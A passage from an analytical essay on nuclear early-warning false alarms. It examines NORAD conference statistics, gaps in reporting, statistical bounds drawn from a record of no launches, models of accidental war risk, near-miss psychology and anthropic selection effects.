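From January 1979 to June 1980, according to Hart and Goldwater, officers held 3,703 routine missile display conferences and another 147 on detections that might have threatened North America. Nobody had ever called a missile attack conference. There were four threat assessment conferences, on the falling rocket body of 3 October 1979, the simulated attack of 9 November 1979, the Soviet training launches of 15 March 1980 and the faulty chip of 3 June 1980. Only the March conference was about real missiles. One of them had a projected threat area that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to *Threat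 Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980).

The routine conferences mostly dealt with minor operational matters. Some were about heat sources that satellites had detected in the atmosphere or on the ground. Staff also called a conference when they moved or adjusted a sensor in a way that might produce odd readings.

Barbara Marsh, a US Navy lieutenant, obtained a longer series from NORAD for her master's thesis. Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, gives these figures:

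| Year | Routine conferences | Conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |
| **Total** | 17,796 | 999 | 6 |

The first two columns add up to nearly 19,000 conferences in seven years, but calling them all false alarms would be misleading. The routine conferences dealt with events that nobody took for a threatening or ambiguous launch. Many of the other 999 probably concerned real missiles on test flights, since Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* describes NORAD routinely following the same procedure for foreign launches.

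Conferences on possible threats became six times as common between 1977 and 1983. Marsh attributes the increase to NORAD bringing more sensitive sensors into service, the Soviet Union testing more missiles, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff changing the criteria for calling a conference. None of these reasons implies that the equipment was malfunctioning six times as often.

The number of alarms also depends on how sensitive operators make the system. According to Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, a 2011 US Strategic Command instruction describes the rate of anomalous reports as adjustable but impossible to reduce to zero. The instruction allows few errors in warnings of attacks on the United States, but commanders accept more false reports in exchange for faster warning when short-range missiles are aimed at forces abroad.

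### Alarms that no conference recorded

NORAD's figures are weakest on alarms caused by computer and communications faults, the kind that caused the most worry. NORAD kept no record of these faults before June 1980, though its spokesmen thought they might happen two or three times a year. They were additional to the routine conferences, all of which Hart and Goldwater attribute to something a sensor had actually detected or to a change in the sensors.

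A fault could also occur without triggering a conference, as happened on 28 May 1980. The National Security Archive counts three incidents that May and June, but only the one on 3 June led to a threat assessment conference.

Even the smallest numbers in the table may be wrong. Odom's *Daily Report Item* to Brzezinski of 21 June 1978 describes a threat assessment conference that afternoon. It ended after seven minutes, when NORAD found a computer error in the system of a warning radar in North Dakota. Odom called it the third such conference of the year, but NORAD's figure for the whole of 1978 is two. He may have miscounted, or NORAD may have used a stricter definition. Because Odom and NORAD disagree about so few events, there is some reason to doubt the totals in the thousands as well.

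The zeros for 1981 to 1983 may partly reflect a narrow definition and a change in procedure. Marsh writes that no false alarms had occurred since 1980, but she counts an alarm as false only if it led to a threat assessment conference. She also explains that NORAD had changed its procedure. If the sensor site did not confirm a launch, NORAD's commander would now probably stop and look for a fault, so a repeat of June 1980 might not be counted in the last column.

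Charles Bowsher, the head of Congress's audit office, was less reassuring about the same years. In *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985), he testified that NORAD had dealt with the faults of 1979 and 1980 but that "false events have not stopped", though he didn't say how many there had been. He also said that NORAD's computers and those at the other three command posts still processed data differently, so the same input could lead to different assessments. The number of alarms therefore depends partly on which command post's assessments are counted. The Air Force had recognised these differences in 1980 and had fixed about half of them in five years.

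The National Security Archive's 2022 release on the years 1977 to 1980 adds detail about particular calls. It also covers a type of conference that Hart and Goldwater do not list, called NUCFLASH after the code word for an incident that could risk nuclear war.

NORAD has chosen not to release false alarm rates since the mid-1980s, according to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013). *Could U.S.-Russia tensions go nuclear?*, an essay reposted by Hot Air in 2015, says that American warning teams have to assess sensor data urgently at least once a day and take a second close look once or twice a week. An opinion piece is weak evidence for such numbers, but the second figure is close to NORAD's for 1979.

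Alarms outside the strategic system are even harder to count. A Russian exercise set off a warning of an incoming missile at Ramstein, an American air base in Germany, and another base in Germany had a similar alarm in 2017. Global Zero's *Nuclear False Alarms* calls such events common but says it is difficult to know how often they happen.

### The other nuclear states

No comparable series exists for the Soviet Union. Despite the lack of documents, Podvig has fairly high confidence that the most serious incidents are known. He may be right about alarms that reached the political leadership, because several people would have remembered one. His confidence is harder to share for alarms that stopped at the General Staff, because he cites accounts in which alarms got that far fairly regularly, but published histories describe only a handful. Even the American record, which draws on a Senate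 inquiry and large declassified archives, lacked the alarm of 28 May 1980 until 2012.

The rate of Russian false alarms may have risen after the Cold War. Blair (2007) thought that Russia's warning system had decayed and was more likely to produce false alarms than its Soviet predecessor. He also thought that the risk of a launch on false warning was normally somewhat lower, because relations had improved and both sides were more willing to discount a warning. In the notation for expected launches, this means a higher *n* and a lower *h* or *L*. Russia has since launched new warning satellites, and its relations with the United States have become much worse, so neither judgment is a reliable guide to 2026.

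China's warning system is a worry because it is new. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) pointed out that false alarms are more common early in a system's life. It hoped to influence a Chinese debate about whether to build a warning system and put missiles on high alert. China has since put warning satellites into orbit, but no figures on their alarms seem to be public.

In the best-known recent incident between India and Pakistan, in March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile that landed in Pakistan. India acknowledged the accident two days later, after Pakistan had announced it. Outsiders learned of the accident because the missile crossed a border, which a false alarm on a screen doesn't do.

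Eric Schlosser, whose book on nuclear accidents Blair reviewed, told Dan Drollette (2023), in *Interview with Eric Schlosser*, that nobody knows how many nuclear weapons accidents there have been worldwide. He said the American figures leave out the close calls of Russia, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, North Korea and China. He suggested using a country's rate of industrial accidents as a rough guide. That rate is a sensible proxy for how safely people handle weapons, but a less obvious one for how often satellites and radars give false warnings.

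### Why people don't report

Phillips stressed the wish to avoid blame and protect a unit's reputation. Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* also points to ambiguity, since the cause of an incident is often unclear and those who write it up can choose the version that suits them. Secrecy then keeps one unit from hearing about another's mistake, and all of this can happen without a conspiracy or even much dishonesty.

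The resulting gap can be large. The US Department of Defense lists 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. Schlosser obtained a declassified document listing about 1,000 accidents and incidents between July 1957 and March 1967, roughly a hundred times as many per year. He says many were trivial, but two leading safety engineers at Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, had never seen the document and had not heard of many of the events in it.

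Schlosser uncovered one accident that was clearly more serious than many on the official list. By his count, half of the 32 accidents on that list could not have led to a nuclear explosion. In January 1961, an American fighter at Lakenheath air base in England dropped its fuel tanks on the runway by mistake, and the resulting fire engulfed a hydrogen bomb under the aircraft. Firefighters put it out before the bomb's high explosives could detonate. The American and British governments both denied the accident.

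A single unit would find it harder to hide a false alarm that led to a conference than a weapons accident, because a conference involves officers at several command posts. An alarm that one crew resolves by itself can go unrecorded much more easily, and Schlosser says that crews rarely wrote down their routine mistakes with weapons.

Written records can also stay unavailable for decades. The US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980), a progress report on fixing that June's fault, became public only after an appeals panel declassified it in January 2025. Blair wrote a study of command problems and launch on warning for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. The Pentagon classified it so highly that nobody has been able to find it, according to the National Security Archive (2019).

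Missing alarms can make an error rate look too high or too low. Suppose a record contains thirty false alarms and officers misjudged one of them, an error rate of about 3 per cent. If they also correctly rejected seventy alarms without logging them, the true rate is 1 per cent. If they instead hid three more alarms that they misjudged, it is 12 per cent. Routine successes and embarrassing failures both tend to go unrecorded, and nobody knows which group is larger.

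### What a clean record can show

No false alarm has led to a nuclear launch, so every count has zero failures. That doesn't make the chance of failure zero. Suppose each of *n* alarms has the same independent probability *p* of leading to a launch. The chance of getting through all of them is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives a 95 per cent upper bound. If *p* were any higher, the chance of a clean record would have been less than 5 per cent. For large *n* the bound is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

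For Hart and Goldwater's 147 possible threats, the bound is 3/147, or about 2 per cent per alarm. These alarms came at a rate of 98 a year, so a 2 per cent chance of war from each would mean about two nuclear wars a year. Eighteen months without a war can't exclude even that rate at the 95 per cent level, so we learn nothing new from the calculation.

A longer record gives a tighter yearly bound, but the number of alarms in it makes no difference. With *r* alarms a year for *T* years, the bound per alarm is 3/(*rT*), and multiplying by *r* gives a yearly bound of 3/*T*. Forty years without nuclear war therefore give a bound of 7.5 per cent a year, whether officers faced ten alarms a year or ten thousand. Barrett and colleagues make a similar calculation for the 37 years from 1975 to 2012 and get 8 per cent, which they expect many readers to find too high to be a useful test.

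The denominator does matter for the reliability of each decision. Since no missile attack conference is known to have taken place, the American counts put an upper bound on the chance that an alarm gets as far as the president:

| What counts as an alarm | Number, 1977 to 1983 | Upper bound per alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Any missile display conference | 18,795 | 0.016% |
| A conference on a possible threat | 999 | 0.3% |
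| A threat assessment conference | 6 | 39% |

The last figure uses the exact formula because 3/*n* is a poor approximation when *n* is small. American officers look almost infallible under the first definition, but under the last they might have passed more than a third of serious alarms to the president and still have had a clean record by luck.

The last row is the most relevant to Petrov, because Barrett and colleagues treat the 1983 false alarm as roughly equivalent to a threat assessment conference. The other rows include many easier cases, such as test missiles clearly headed for the ocean. Keeping thousands of those cases from escalating shows that the routine procedure worked, but it is weak evidence of what officers would do when a computer reports five missiles with the highest reliability.

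The formula also depends on all alarms being alike, and an alarm in a crisis would differ from those of 1977 to 1983. In Blair's account, which Barrett and colleagues quote, NORAD gave intelligence about Soviet intentions as much weight as satellites or radars, and any two of the three were enough for a high-confidence warning. In a tense enough crisis, one false sensor reading could therefore have been enough. NORAD would also have treated the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack.

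### From alarm rates to the risk of war

Several researchers have used NORAD's counts to estimate the risk of accidental war directly. Their answers depend mostly on what they assume about launching.

Marsh derived two very different estimates of the wait for an accidental war from the same six threat assessment conferences. She treated them as six false alarms in six years, or one a year, although her table covers seven years and one of the six concerned real Soviet missiles. If a president were willing to launch on a warning from one kind of sensor, a single false alarm could be enough, and the expected wait might be as short as a year. If satellites and radars both had to indicate an attack, two false alarms would have to occur within 27 minutes of each other, and Marsh put the expected wait for that at 19,467 years or more.

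She calls the second policy launch under attack, but it still means launching before any warhead has exploded. Her huge number also depends on the two false alarms being independent. A fault in a computer that handles both kinds of data could cause both at once, and two of the alarms in her count came from faults in NORAD's computers and communications.

In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) modelled the steps from an alarm to a launch during a crisis. They concluded that missiles with short flight times would leave leaders almost no time to decide unless they adopted launch on warning, and saw evidence that both superpowers expected to do this in a serious crisis. Given that policy and NORAD's data on false alarms, they estimated that about half of lengthy crises would produce an alarm severe enough to trigger an attack.

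A simple version of such a model shows where a figure like this can come from. Barrett and colleagues, who borrow from Wallace's model, assume that the time needed to resolve an alarm varies randomly around a mean of *y* minutes. If leaders have *w* minutes to decide, the chance that an alarm is still unresolved when their time runs out is

*e*<sup>−*w*/*y*</sup>.

At the 1983 rate of 255 possible threats a year, a thirty-day crisis would contain about 21. Suppose officers take 3.5 minutes on average to resolve each one. If they have 12 minutes to decide, about 3 per cent would still be unresolved at the deadline, and the chance of at least one such alarm during the crisis would be 49 per cent. With 20 minutes the chance would be 7 per cent, and with 5 minutes 99 per cent. The time available matters far more than the exact number of alarms.

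Wallace and colleagues' weakest assumption is that an alarm that runs past the deadline leads to a launch. A leader can also let the deadline pass and retaliate later with whatever survives. Marsh had criticised an earlier model by two of them, Sennott and Crissey, for making retaliation automatic at the deadline and for counting every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm. To turn an even chance of disaster in a crisis into a yearly risk, one must also know how often such crises happen, which Wallace and colleagues did not estimate.

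Barrett and colleagues tried to fill this gap. They drew their alarm rates at random from Marsh's seven years of data and assumed that the Soviet or Russian system produced alarms at the same rates as the American one. They put the yearly chance of a severe crisis at between 0 and 6 per cent, with 2 per cent the most likely value, or one Cuban missile crisis in fifty years. In the model, each crisis lasted between 13 and 30 days. They ran the model 10,000 times with different inputs.

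The mean result was a 2 per cent chance per year of an American or Russian launch in response to a false alarm. The median was 0.9 per cent, and 90 per cent of the results lay between 0.02 and 7 per cent. About half of the mean risk came from periods of low tension. Assuming that leaders never believe an alarm in such periods lowered the mean to 1 per cent and the median to 0.3 per cent. The median also fell from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent if both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, which would give leaders more time.

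The chance that leaders would launch once an alarm had reached them has the least evidence of any part of the model. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Appendix and Supplement*, base the low-tension figure on a single case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, in which Russia did not launch. They start by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and one case without a launch brings the average down from a half to a third. They found no cases during a crisis, so that average stays at a half. Even the 1995 case is doubtful, because it depends on whether Yeltsin really considered a response.

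Someone who accepts Podvig's account of Soviet procedure would put the chance of a launch in quiet times much lower. If it were 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 3, the low-tension half of the risk would fall from about 1 per cent a year to 0.03 per cent. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that the shortcomings of their method may be most obvious here.

In their model, Barrett and colleagues estimate the chance that a threat assessment conference leads to a missile attack conference from the number of past conferences that didn't. If they assume fewer past conferences, there is less evidence that the chance is low, so the estimated chance per conference rises and offsets much of the effect of the lower count. In a simplified version with six conferences every seven years for 37 years, halving the number of conferences lowers the estimated yearly rate of missile attack conferences by only about 6 per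 cent. Better counts would therefore improve this part of the model less than one might expect.

Later work has had no better series to use. Barrett's 2016 paper for RAND describes ways an inadvertent war could begin, including an early-warning false alarm and a false reading by Russia's Dead Hand system. Martin Hellman, an American engineer who applies reactor safety methods to nuclear deterrence, had earlier put the risk of nuclear war from all sources at around 1 per cent a year, without using alarm rates. He points out that crises vary in severity and are hard to rank, unlike a cooling pump, which either works or fails. But he thinks an estimate can be useful even if it is accurate only to within a factor of ten or a hundred. The top of Barrett's 90 per cent range is 350 times the bottom.

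## Whether a near miss is evidence of danger or of safety

In every near miss, something went wrong and then something stopped it. People who agree on the facts can still disagree about which matters more, as they do about the false alarm of 9 November 1979, when NORAD's screens showed a simulated Soviet attack as if it were real.

Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, treats that morning's false alarm as a warning. He credits the remaining safeguards, "and our luck", with preventing a nuclear exchange so far. Officers doubted the alarm partly because relations with Moscow were fairly calm, but the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan within months. Wright adds that the situation would have been much more serious if the radars had happened to detect an unrelated launch. This was plausible, since Soviet forces fired four training missiles the following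 March.

Harold Brown's account to President Carter supports reading the near miss as evidence of safety, because the officers followed their procedure and rejected the warning within minutes. But Wright quotes Marshal Shulman of the State Department as saying that such alerts were not rare and that there was a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me".

March, Sproull and Tamuz write in *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (1991, reprinted 2003) that organisations that have to learn from rare events often must choose whether to treat a near miss as evidence of danger or of safety. When a pilot narrowly avoids a collision, the event is evidence both that the threat is real and that pilots can deal with it. The article suggests treating what happened as one draw from many possible histories, so that a collision that nearly occurred can teach something too. But people have to imagine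 the other histories, and they imagine different ones. March and colleagues also note that organisations need to agree on an interpretation as well as get it right, and a comfortable interpretation is easier to agree on.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

Scott Sagan built *The Limits of Safety* around two theories with opposite predictions about hazardous organisations. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems with both interactive complexity (parts affect each other in ways nobody foresaw) and tight coupling (trouble spreads faster than people can understand it). Extra safety devices may make matters worse by adding complexity. Researchers such as Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts developed high reliability theory from studies of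 air traffic control and aircraft carriers. They credited those organisations' good safety records to expertise, a high priority on safety and attention to small problems.

Sagan chose American nuclear weapons as a hard test of Perrow's theory because their record looks very reliable. He still mostly agreed with Perrow. The false warnings from Moorestown and Laredo in October 1962 fit his argument well, because they came from radars that the Air Force had hurriedly set up as an extra safeguard against missiles from Cuba.

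But Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, write that a reader could take his cases as a story of luck or of a robust, well-defended system. They blame loose definitions on both sides. Perrow put nuclear weapons and early warning in his most accident-prone category, yet no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, while oil refineries and chemical plants, which he rated as less complex and less tightly coupled, have many accidents. Perrow admitted that he might have guessed an industry's coupling partly from how often it had accidents. His critics made a similar mistake when they cited air traffic control as a tightly coupled system that works. Leveson and colleagues argue that it is safe because its designers deliberately made it loosely coupled, with separate sectors and enough space between aircraft for a controller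 to correct a mistake.

The point about detonations is weaker than it looks, because a clean record can't rule out a small yearly risk. But treating coupling as a design choice is useful for analyzing warning chains. A country that plans to ride out an attack before retaliating loosens the coupling between an alarm and a launch. Under launch on warning, the same alarm, seen by the same officers, comes much closer to causing a launch.

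In high reliability theory, a preoccupation with failure is one hallmark of a reliable organisation, and *Categorizing errors in high-reliability organizations* describes near misses as early signs of weakness. An organisation that cites its near misses as proof of its safety therefore doesn't meet the theory's standard for reliability.

### What near misses do to people

Experiments suggest that people usually treat a near miss as evidence of safety. In the first study in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students, NASA staff and NASA contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had ended in success, failure or a near miss that avoided failure only by chance. They rated the near-miss manager about as well as the successful one, and both significantly better than the one who failed.

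Dillon and Tinsley next studied what people did. In one experiment, students operated a simulated Mars rover for payoffs and had to weigh progress against damage to its wheels. Everyone saw the same data on failures, but one group also read a paragraph about near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often. They felt safer, though they hadn't necessarily lowered their estimate of the odds of failure.

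Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, varied how people understood a near miss in decisions about evacuating before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and drilling for oil in deep water. People took more risk after an episode they saw as a disaster that did not happen (a "resilient" near miss), but were more willing to take precautions after one they saw as a disaster that almost happened (a "vulnerable" near miss).

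*Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) reports a later hurricane experiment with a control group that heard nothing about earlier storms. People who learned of a harmless near miss were less likely to protect themselves than either the control group or people who learned of a near miss with visible damage. Learning of a harmless near miss made people more optimistic in general, which explained part of the effect, but did not change their appetite for risk. Frightening details may only remove the false comfort, leaving people about as careful as if they had heard nothing.

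Expertise doesn't seem to protect people from false reassurance after a near miss. Specialists in risk analysis and natural disasters also bought less insurance, and some bought none, according to a Newswise summary of related research. Airlines respond better to near misses when the danger is obvious. Peter Madsen, who studied their safety records, told Newswise that near misses that seem benign "might be slipping through the cracks", and that some deviations were so common that the industry no longer saw them as a problem.

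Dillon's *Close encounters* describes contrary evidence from a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of two hurricanes that threatened South Carolina in 1996. Many residents had evacuated for the first, which missed them, but that experience played only a minor part in whether they left for the second.

The participants were more like the officials who read a report on an alarm afterwards and decide whether to pay for a separate test computer. None of them was deciding whether to believe a missile warning. Brown's remark to Carter that the human safeguards had "worked well" in June 1980 presents the alarms as a resilient near miss, the version that made people in the experiments less careful. Popular accounts of Petrov do the opposite by exaggerating how close war was, which may counteract complacency but makes them less accurate.

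The participants had also seen data on how often failures occurred, so they learned little from a lucky escape. Nobody has such data for nuclear alarms. Someone who doesn't know how strong a safeguard is should trust it slightly more each time it holds, but how much more has to be calculated.

### Whether luck explains anything

Benoît Pelopidas, who reported on the workshop about the Norwegian rocket, thinks the reassuring reading assumes too much, because a crisis can end peacefully without having been managed well. In *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017), he argues that scholars and officials are overconfident about managing nuclear crises because they leave out luck. He calls an escape lucky if it didn't depend on anyone's control, or if it happened even though control had failed.

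Some of the people involved were more willing to mention luck. Dean Acheson, who advised President Kennedy during the Cuban missile crisis, later attributed its outcome to "plain dumb luck". Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said much the same about the crisis and about an accident at Goldsboro, North Carolina, in January 1961, when a B-52 bomber broke up with two hydrogen bombs aboard. Drollette quotes McNamara telling Pentagon officials in 1963 that a nuclear explosion had been averted by "literally the failure of two wires to cross".

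Outcomes attributed to luck may instead be due to safeguards nobody has studied. In 1969 Parker Jones, a safety engineer at Sandia, wrote that a single low-voltage switch had stood between the United States and a catastrophe at Goldsboro. He meant this as a criticism, but engineers had installed the switch to prevent an accidental explosion, and none occurred.

Gennady Khromov told Podvig that a Soviet launch order had to wait for detonations. Before that conversation, an outsider could easily have put the peaceful end of Soviet false alarms down to chance. If Khromov was right, this rule explains much of what looked like luck. Officers' distrust of their unreliable equipment was probably a safeguard too, though nobody designed it.

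This reply works only if someone can name the safeguard and check that it was there. Otherwise people could use it to explain away any escape. People also don't maintain safeguards they haven't noticed. Better warning equipment, for example, could reduce the officers' distrust. Pelopidas's complaint about overconfidence therefore still holds even if most of what people call luck turns out to have causes.

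### A hundred alarms and no launch

Suppose there have been 100 serious alarms and no launch. The real number is uncertain, but a round one will do. On a dangerous model, each alarm had an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a launch. On a safe model, the chance was 0.01 per cent. The probability of a clean record is

0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.37 on the dangerous model, and

0.9999<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.99 on the safe one.

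The record therefore favours the safe model by only 2.7 to 1, even though the danger is a hundred times lower in that model than in the other. A model with no risk at all would do only slightly better. Someone who first thought the two models equally likely should now give the safe one a 73 per cent chance. They should still expect an 18 per cent chance of a launch over the next 100 alarms, down from 32 per cent before seeing the record. It would take about 300 alarms without a launch to favour the safe model by 20 to 1. These calculations ignore the possibility that a launch might leave no one alive to make them.

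In the models, the danger is also constant, but people repair things after a scare. After six nuclear warheads were mishandled in 2007, the US Air Force changed its handling rules and put placards on stored weapons, according to Chatham House. Strategic Air Command changed its instructions after June 1980. If repairs work, an episode can show both that a system was dangerous at the time and that it is safer now. Chatham House warns that secrecy hinders this kind of learning.

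What should happen to the estimate when historians discover another near miss? Say that a country has had *k* near misses in *T* years and that the same last barrier held each time. Near misses have then occurred at a rate of *k*/*T* a year. A reader with no idea how good the barrier is might treat every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, as Barrett and colleagues did in their 2013 model. After the barrier has held *k* times, the estimated chance that it fails next time is 1/(*k* + 2), so the estimated yearly risk is

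*k* / [*T*(*k* + 2)].

Over forty years, one near miss implies a risk of 0.8 per cent a year, ten imply 2.1 per cent and a hundred imply 2.5 per cent. The first few are evidence of danger, but later ones add very little to the estimated risk because the barrier also held each time.

The answer changes if a reader has good independent reason to think that the barrier fails about once in 1,000 times. Going from ten near misses to a hundred then raises the estimated risk about ninefold, from 0.025 to 0.23 per cent a year. This may be why safety engineers, who often know their barriers' failure rates, find near misses more alarming than other people do. Learning of another near miss in the same forty years does not lower the estimated overall risk in either case. Although it makes the barrier look more reliable, it also means that the barrier is needed more often.

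### How far each alarm got

Whether a launch happened does little to distinguish the safe model from the dangerous one, because both predict that it almost never will. Their predictions differ much more on how far alarms get. Suppose four independent, equally reliable barriers stand between an alarm and a launch. To match the figures above, each barrier has to fail about 32 per cent of the time on the dangerous model and 10 per cent on the safe one.

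| Out of 100 alarms, the number expected to get past | Dangerous model | Safe model |
|---|---|---|
| The first barrier | 32 | 10 |
| The second barrier | 10 | 1 |
| The third barrier | 3 | 0.1 |
| The fourth barrier, causing a launch | 1 | 0.01 |

If investigators found that none of the 100 alarms had got past the second barrier, the evidence would favour the safe model by about 14,000 to 1. If exactly three had got past the third barrier and the last barrier had stopped them all, it would favour the dangerous model by nearly 700 to 1. Both cases involve 100 alarms and no launch, so a historian learns far more by establishing how many barriers were left in each episode than by only counting episodes.

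On this measure, the 1983 false alarm is fairly weak evidence of danger, because Petrov rejected it with three command posts still above him. The B-59 incident is stronger evidence, because perhaps only the captain's self-control was left as a safeguard.

The level to which an alarm was raised may not show whether people believed it. In June 1980 a duty officer raised the level when everyone already thought the data were wrong, and in the Soviet Union the computers passed alarms up automatically. NORAD raised six of 999 possible threats to a threat assessment conference and none to a missile attack conference. That appears to be evidence of safety, but investigators would also need to know who believed the alarm at each post.

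The calculation is also valid only if the barriers fail independently. Three posts that each accept one false alarm in ten would all accept the same false alarm once in 1,000 times if their errors were independent. If half of each post's errors come from a fault that affects all three at once, they all accept it about once in 20 times. Leveson and colleagues give the space shuttle *Challenger* as an example of backups that were not independent. Its joints had a second rubber seal as a backup, which helped persuade managers that a launch in cold weather was safe, but the failure of the first seal led to the failure of the second. The direct sensor feeds of June 1980 were a better backup because the faulty chip could not corrupt them.

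It also matters whether a barrier held by design or by chance, because one that held by chance may not be there next time. The radar check of November 1979 would be there again, but calm relations with Moscow or an officer like Petrov might not be. The role of the officer could be tested directly with the "noise audits" that Chatham House recommends, in which an organisation gives many experts the same case and measures how much their answers differ. If 48 of 50 officers rejected a simulated copy of Petrov's alarm, their training would deserve most of the credit, whereas if only 25 did, the outcome depended heavily on who was on duty. Officers who know they are being tested may behave differently, but the result would still be better evidence than another account of 1983.

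### A hundred near misses for every disaster

Some writers use a ratio of near misses to accidents from industry instead of examining the barriers. Tinsley writes in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that many or most man-made disasters follow near misses, which is part of the ratio's appeal. But this doesn't tell us how many near misses lead to a disaster, and it again selects on the outcome, because people search for earlier near misses only after a disaster.

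*What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies the ratio to nuclear war. It cites industrial research that found 50 to 100 near misses for every accident, and other surveys that found 300, 600 and 3,000. The essay uses 100, arguing that the kinds of hazard with the fewest near misses per disaster will cause most disasters. It counts between 10 and 100 nuclear near misses.

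In its summary, the essay assumes many more near misses than are publicly known and infers that nuclear war was very likely and that we live in an improbable world. But its main text says that the absence of war needs no such explanation, which is right for the known cases. If each near miss had a 1 in 100 chance of causing a war, 50 of them would pass without one about 60 per cent of the time. The summary's conclusion depends almost entirely on the hidden cases it assumes.

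One commenter showed how loose the method is. With one near miss in each year of cold war and a ratio of 100, the commenter got a 63 per cent chance of nuclear winter per century. One near miss every ten years and a ratio of 3,000 gave 0.21 per cent. (The first figure is really an expected number of disasters, and the chance of at least one is 47 per cent.)

The ratio of near misses to accidents depends on what counts as an accident. An analysis of 1,753,498 accidents at 297 companies, described in the safety magazine ISHN, found 600 near misses, 30 cases of property damage and ten minor injuries for each major injury. That is only about 15 near misses per accident of any kind. The ratio depends just as much on what counts as a near miss. A ratio of 100 near misses per war predicts 0.13 nuclear wars from the 13 cases in the Chatham House study by Lewis and colleagues. From NORAD's 999 possible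 threats, it predicts ten wars in seven years, and the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 23,000. So the ratio can't hold for routine alarms, and the record is too short to test it for the most serious ones.

There is also no particular reason to expect missile warnings to have the same ratio as factories. Leveson and colleagues insist that risks can be compared only between similar hazards, because one must always ask "likelihood of what?" At most, the ratio could be a starting guess. Someone who gave that guess as much weight as a real record of one nuclear war in 100 near misses should, after another 100 near misses without a war, lower the estimated chance of war per near miss to about 1 in 200.

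*A Model for the Probability of Nuclear War* (2018), by Seth Baum, Robert de Neufville and Anthony Barrett, takes a more careful approach. Baum and Barrett had also worked on the 2013 model of false alarms. The 2018 model sets out 14 routes to nuclear war, which differ in whether a crisis or a conventional war comes first, whether anyone intends to escalate and whether a false alarm is involved. The paper also lists 60 historical incidents that might have led to nuclear war. Separating the routes is better than using a single ratio because the barriers that remain between a peacetime false alarm and nuclear war differ from those that remain when a captain is under attack at sea.

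Separating the routes, however, leaves fewer cases on each. Sixty incidents over 14 routes is about four per route, and if none of the four led to war, the chance of war per incident could still be as high as 53 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The list also has the same selection problems as every other list of near misses. The model is most useful for showing which steps need evidence, and much of that evidence would have to come from studying the barriers through exercises, tests and records of who believed what.

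## What survivors can learn from the absence of nuclear war

The fourth premise is that decades without nuclear war confirm that human judgment works in warning chains. A blog post, *Anthropic Arguments and MAD* (2013), describes a common objection to a similar claim, that mutual fear of destruction kept the peace. According to the objection, if any of several near misses had gone slightly differently, both sides would have launched and we wouldn't be here. We could only have observed success, so we don't know how well the fear worked. The same objection could be made to the claim about officers' judgment.

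The objection combines two claims. One is that a nuclear war would have left nobody to observe it, which is probably false. The other is that we learn nothing from a success we were bound to observe, which is doubtful even for catastrophes that would kill everyone.

### Lost records and missing observers

Survivorship bias is the error of treating the cases that lasted as typical of all the cases that began. Usually the failures left evidence that never reached the person looking for it. Captain Bassett had died before anyone published the story of the launch order on Okinawa, and a crew that misread an alarm has good reason to keep quiet. Better archives would help, and even a historian whose own survival was never at risk would face the same gaps in the record.

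Anthropic selection is different, because the failure removes the people who would have recorded it. No archive can correct for that.

Lost documents and anthropic selection bias different parts of the nuclear record. Lost documents distort what we know about the alarms, but they can't explain the absence of nuclear war since 1945, because we would know about a nuclear war without them. Anthropic selection can distort only the evidence about whether a war happened, because everyone survives to describe an alarm that officers wrongly believed but that ended harmlessly.

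### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) named this second bias and gave a formula for it in *Anthropic Shadow*. The paper is mainly about asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars, whose danger scientists estimate partly from traces of past events.

Let *P* be the chance that a catastrophe happens in some period, and *Q* the chance that humanity survives it. Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth, with *P* = 0.5 and *Q* = 0.1. The catastrophe strikes 500 of them and leaves observers on 50. The other 500 are untouched. So 550 planets have someone to study the past, and 50 of those find a catastrophe there, which is 1 in 11, or 0.09. In general, the probability that observers find the catastrophe in their past is

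*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*).

The numerator is the number of planets that suffered the catastrophe and kept their observers, and the denominator is the number of all planets with observers. Taking 0.09 as the true chance would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. For rarer catastrophes, the factor rises towards 1/*Q*, which is 10 in this example. The factor grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history can't support any confidence about events that would certainly kill everyone.

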